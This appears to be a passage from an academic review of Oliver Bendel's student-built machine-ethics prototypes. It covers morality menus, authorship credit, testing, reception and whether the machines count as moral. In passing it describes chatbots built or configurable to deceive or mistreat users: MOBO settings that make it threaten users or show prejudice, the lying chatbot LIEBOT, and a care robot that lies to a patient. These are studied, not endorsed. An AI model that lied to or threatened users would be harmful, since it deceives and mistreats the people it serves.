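The morality menu applies the same idea to a single machine. It lists rules, and the user switches each one on or off with a slider. Bendel first designed menus for LADYBIRD and for a voice assistant like Google Duplex, which makes reservations by telephone.

According to *The Birth of the Morality Menu*, three students, Ozan Firat, Levin Padayatty and Yusuf Or, then implemented a menu for a chatbot called MOBO between June 2019 and January 2020. The user enters some personal information and sets nine rules that determine, for example, whether MOBO compliments the user, shows prejudice or makes threats against the user. MOBO also addresses the user by name, and formally or informally depending on the setting.

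If users can set all nine switches independently, there are 512 possible combinations (2⁹). But each switch is only on or off, so a user cannot ask for occasional compliments. The developers also still decide which rules appear in the menu. The menu transfers the user's preferences to the machine whether or not they are good, and because the developers included threats and prejudice, a user can create a chatbot that most people would call immoral.

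Letting users choose how a chatbot treats them does little harm. User settings are more of a problem when a voice assistant phones a restaurant, because the person who answers had no say in them. To protect other people, a maker would have to keep some rules fixed.

MOML, Simon Giller's markup language, can store the rules that a person sets in such a menu. Giller tested the format in one scenario, according to the thesis summary reproduced with *The CARE-MOMO Project*. He left a controlled vocabulary of terms and commands to future work. Without one, two manufacturers could interpret the same rule in a MOML file differently.

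In 2022, Marc Heimann wrote a bachelor's thesis, supervised by Bendel, in which he designed a morality menu for Lio, a care robot made by the Swiss company F&P Robotics. Lio could already move around, perceive its surroundings and talk, but users could not adapt it to their moral and social preferences. Heimann's prototype, CARE-MOMO, has sliders in three categories that let the person receiving care switch functions on and off.

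The case for user control is stronger for a care robot than for a vacuum cleaner, because the person who sets the rules is also the one it looks after. Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, also avoids giving care robots fixed moral standards, and *Machine Ethics in Care* examines a proposal to design them as "moral avatars" of their users.

However, a patient's wishes may conflict with their safety or with the duties of the nursing staff. For example, a patient might want to switch off a function that alerts a nurse after a fall. Some patients may also be too ill or confused to understand what a slider does. The care home would then have to decide who may change the settings.

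*A CARE-MOMO for Lio*, the project announcement, states that the sliders support patients' autonomy and ensure their well-being, but cites no test with patients. The abstract of Bendel and Heimann's paper describes the prototype as a demonstration that can help F&P Robotics decide what to include in its product, and mentions testing in care facilities as a later step for the company. Heimann's work therefore shows that a care robot can have a morality menu, but not yet that patients can use one or would benefit from it.

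## Judging the results: credit, testing and influence

Most of Bendel's projects, like CARE-MOMO, ended with a working demonstration. Judging them means asking who did the work, how well the machines were tested, whether other researchers noticed them, and whether "moral machine" is a fair name.

### Who gets the credit

FHNW's publication database lists *The Liebot Project* (2016) under Bendel, Kevin Schwegler and Bradley Richards. It lists the follow-up paper, *Towards Kant Machines* (2017), under only Bendel and Richards, with "no" entered for student work. Schwegler had programmed LIEBOT as a student, so he seems to have lost the credit for his work.

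The database entry is probably just incomplete. In the bibliography of *Das LIEBOT-Projekt*, Bendel credits the 2017 paper to all three authors and also cites Schwegler's thesis. The mistake still matters because anyone who copies the entry's ready-made citation leaves Schwegler out.

Students who wrote a thesis generally received more credit than those who worked in a team. Schwegler, David Studer, Marc Heimann and Myriam Rellstab co-wrote papers about their prototypes, and Rellstab was first author of hers. Bendel published on GOODBOT, LADYBIRD and MOBO under his own name, although three students built each of them. Two of HAPPY HEDGEHOG's four developers co-wrote the paper about it. One possible reason for the difference is that writing a paper is extra work after students have their grades, and it is easier to keep one interested person involved than a whole team.

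This pattern is not necessarily unfair, because authorship usually goes to the people who write the text. But the students made ethical decisions as well as writing code. The GOODBOT team changed two of Bendel's seven rules, and Studer added five for BESTBOT. In his 2018 magazine article on BESTBOT, Bendel wrote that "we" had created GOODBOT at the FHNW, and he named none of the students, though his website often does.

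### Why there is no standard test

Counting the hedgehogs that a mower fails to detect is much easier than establishing whether a machine has made the right moral choice, because people disagree about which choice is right.

In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) found no generally accepted test cases for ethical machines. Researchers often used moral dilemmas instead, usually the trolley problem, and counted a machine as successful if it resolved the dilemma in a particular way. Another dilemma concerns a care robot that could lie to a patient to encourage exercise, which resembles GOODBOT's choice between honesty and kindness. Nallur also compared ten systems, of which only three had undergone user studies and six had code available to download.

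In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) argues that such tests misuse philosophers' thought experiments. His main example is the Moral Machine experiment, an online game that collected nearly 40 million data points on whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. If developers use these answers as a benchmark, a car scores well when it agrees with most of the players, even though public opinion can be wrong. Şahan Hatemo's trolley experiment avoids this problem as long as readers treat it as a description of a language model's answers rather than a grade for the model's morals.

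*Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025), published five years after Nallur's paper, still reported no standard way to evaluate ethical machines. Many researchers devise their own criteria. Some check whether a machine follows a set of ethical guidelines, and others whether it agrees with human judgements. Nearly half of the papers on top-down systems, in which designers supply the rules or principles, contained no evaluation.

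Most of Bendel's machines are top-down systems, and a lack of test results is not unusual for such systems. Zhong and colleagues suspect that many researchers skip evaluation because they have not fully implemented their ideas, but this does not explain the lack of results for GOODBOT or LADYBIRD, because students had built working versions of both.

Zhong and colleagues also describe newer testing tools, such as collections of written moral scenarios for language models and a simulated electricity grid for software that learns, but neither would be much use for testing a robot lawnmower.

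### What a student project can test

Bendel's preference for simple machines makes testing easier, because the designers can decide in advance what counts as success. The mower should stop for a hedgehog, and GOODBOT should give an emergency number when a conversation becomes serious enough.

Decision trees are especially easy to check. A tree with 20 yes-or-no questions, the most that Bendel considers manageable, has only 21 paths from the first question to an endpoint. A student could go through all of them in an afternoon. Nallur reports that mathematically verifying four properties of an autonomous aircraft took four days. But checking a tree's paths shows only that the robot would behave correctly if its sensors were right.

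Sensors need repeated trials. Suppose that HAPPY HEDGEHOG stopped for a heated dummy hedgehog 50 times in a row. A mower that misses 6% of hedgehogs would still have about a 5% chance of doing this (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). With 300 trials, a mower that misses only 1% would have about the same chance of a perfect run. At two minutes each, 300 trials would take ten of the 300 hours that each student has for a practical project. The result would put an upper limit on the error rate, but only for similar grass, weather and dummies.

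Zhong and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment in which a small mobile robot had to avoid a virtual hole. The experimenters then added a stand-in for a human, which the robot was supposed to keep away from the hole, and later a second stand-in to create a dilemma. A student team could test LADYBIRD in similar stages, first on an empty floor, then with a model insect, and then with the insect among red crumbs.

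The GOODBOT team could have asked a counsellor to sort a few hundred messages by seriousness and counted how many the chatbot misjudged. Showing that GOODBOT helps people in distress would have been much harder, because the team would have needed vulnerable participants, ethical approval, trained staff on call and probably months of follow-up. Rellstab's comparison with 20 pupils may be close to the most a student can do in a bachelor's thesis.

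Lack of time excuses a team for not proving that its machine helps people, but hardly for failing to report basic error rates. The grading may also discourage testing, because project management counts for half the grade and a long series of trials might gain a team little.

### What happened to the software

According to *Das LIEBOT-Projekt*, there was no money to repair LIEBOT when its online services failed, and GOODBOT had no budget either. This is a predictable weakness of student projects, because the developers graduate and the next team has its own task and deadline.

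Bendel tried to build on earlier work with BESTBOT. He planned to use Java and AIML, a language for writing chatbot dialogues, because the school had experience with both and taught Java. He also wanted to use results from LIEBOT to make BESTBOT more reliable. BESTBOT was meant to be web-based, partly so that developers could test it and potential users could get to know it.

Knowledge passed from one project to the next, but there is little sign that later teams maintained or extended the same code. It is unclear whether any team published its code. If a team only hands in its code with a report, the lecturer can inspect it but outsiders can't. Nallur included downloadable code in his comparison because trust in an ethical machine requires independent checks of how it behaves.

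Starting afresh also had advantages. Bendel could try many ideas with little effort, and a failed prototype lost a team only one semester's work. He could also switch to new technology quickly, as he did when language models arrived. His focus on one task at a time fits what both surveys recommend. Nallur suggests ethics for specific domains as a step towards ethical machines, and Zhong and colleagues want more research of this kind.

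### How other researchers have received the work

None of the 49 papers that Tolmeijer and colleagues selected for their survey is by Bendel or led by one of his students. Their bibliography includes only one work of Bendel's, the *Handbuch Maschinenethik*, the German handbook of machine ethics that he edited. They cite it as an example of theoretical writing, although it contains a chapter on LIEBOT, which Schwegler had built.

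The survey's method explains some of this. Besides theses, it excluded work on unethical behaviour, such as "a lying program". This criterion would rule out LIEBOT, though the survey does not say which program, if any, this meant. The search terms were in English, which would miss much of Bendel's German work. Bendel published several papers with the AAAI, but the survey's search of AAAI publications returned only four results. The survey also appeared in 2020, before the papers on MOBO and HAPPY HEDGEHOG.

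However, besides searching databases, Tolmeijer and colleagues followed up the related work in the papers they found, and repeated this until they found nothing new that met their criteria. Either those papers seldom mentioned Bendel's prototypes, or the prototypes did not meet the criteria. Neither explanation suggests that the prototypes had much influence on this part of the field by 2020.

Zhong and colleagues include Bendel's 2016 paper on annotated decision trees in their survey. They describe his example of a self-driving car and praise the method for making decisions clear and accessible. They also note that few researchers in the field use decision trees. The paper is the only work by Bendel that they classify, and it presents a design method without a prototype. They meant the survey to be representative rather than exhaustive, so the absence of the student-built machines is only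 weak evidence against the machines.

Surveys can overlook whole areas of research. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine Ethics*, point out that systematic reviews of work before 2020 tended to leave out machines that learn from rewards. Surveys also do not measure how much attention a project gets outside academia. Bendel's chapter on LIEBOT cites an article about robots learning to lie, published in October 2016 by the German Sunday newspaper *Bild am Sonntag*. The newspaper almost certainly reached far more people than the chapter, for which Springer's website showed 235 accesses in 2024. But press coverage mainly shows that an idea interests the public, not that the research is good.

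Teaching is also left out. The projects gave students hundreds of hours of practice in turning a moral rule into software, and most of those students were preparing for jobs in business rather than research. This practice could be the projects' most lasting effect, but someone would have to ask former students whether it changed how they work.

### Moral or merely safe?

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), van Wynsberghe and Robbins object to calling a machine moral just because it avoids harm. They reserve the term "artificial moral agent" for robots that reason about moral situations on their own, in a way that goes beyond safety and security. The sensors on lift doors and the guards on lawnmowers are safety features. Ethics also includes rights, freedom and competing ideas of a good life, so a machine that only prevents harm should be called safe rather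 than moral.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A therapy dog works with vulnerable people and needs reliable training, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. They worry that calling a robot "moral" encourages people to believe it cares about them. This could help a company sell robots, but it would be deceptive.

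Defenders of machine ethics disagree about how much of this to accept. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) counts both implicit and explicit ethical agents as artificial moral agents. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who co-wrote the paper, add that people should blame the designers and builders if such a machine behaves unethically. Fabio Fossa, another co-author, shares some of the critics' concern about language and thinks that words normally used for humans often hinder the debate.

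Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, accept more of the criticism. They do not count merely safe machines, such as a kettle that switches itself off when it draws too much current, as artificial moral agents. But they argue that a machine could be a moral agent within a single domain. They imagine a self-driving car that, when it cannot avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group to maximise happiness. This car would be crude, but it would apply a moral principle to new situations.

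The dispute is about machines in general, but its arguments can also apply to Bendel's prototypes. HAPPY HEDGEHOG looks like a safety feature. If the team had trained the software to recognise garden hoses and the mower had stopped for those, nobody would have called it moral. The moral part was the team's decision that a hedgehog matters more than a tidy lawn. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would presumably compare the detector to a blade guard, and Formosa and Ryan would probably put the mower in the same category as the kettle. On Poulsen and colleagues' broader definition, it could count as an implicit moral agent.

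Calling a mower "moral" might lead its owner to trust it among hedgehogs at night. "Hedgehog detection" is a narrower claim and is easier to test.

GOODBOT has a better claim to be moral because its rules also cover honesty and privacy. However, it does not reason about these values. Its scoring system triggers a response much as a smoke detector sounds an alarm, so van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reasonably deny that it is a moral agent.

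If Formosa and Ryan's car can make a moral judgement by counting pedestrians, perhaps GOODBOT can make one by scoring a user's distress. Formosa and Ryan could reply that the car's program represents a moral principle, whereas GOODBOT's principles may exist mainly in its designers' list of rules. They acknowledge that the line between implicit and explicit agents can be unclear, and GOODBOT seems close to it.

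A false impression of care is also a more serious worry with GOODBOT than with a mower. GOODBOT has to make clear that it is a machine, but a lonely user might still mistake its consoling answers for sympathy.

Alan Winfield, another of Poulsen's co-authors, is sceptical about using artificial moral agents in the real world, but considers it a scientific question whether a computer can model moral behaviour. This is close to Bendel's own aim, and a better defence of his approach than any claim about products. But Winfield also wants to know how such machines perform in experimental trials, and Bendel and his students have published few results of that kind.
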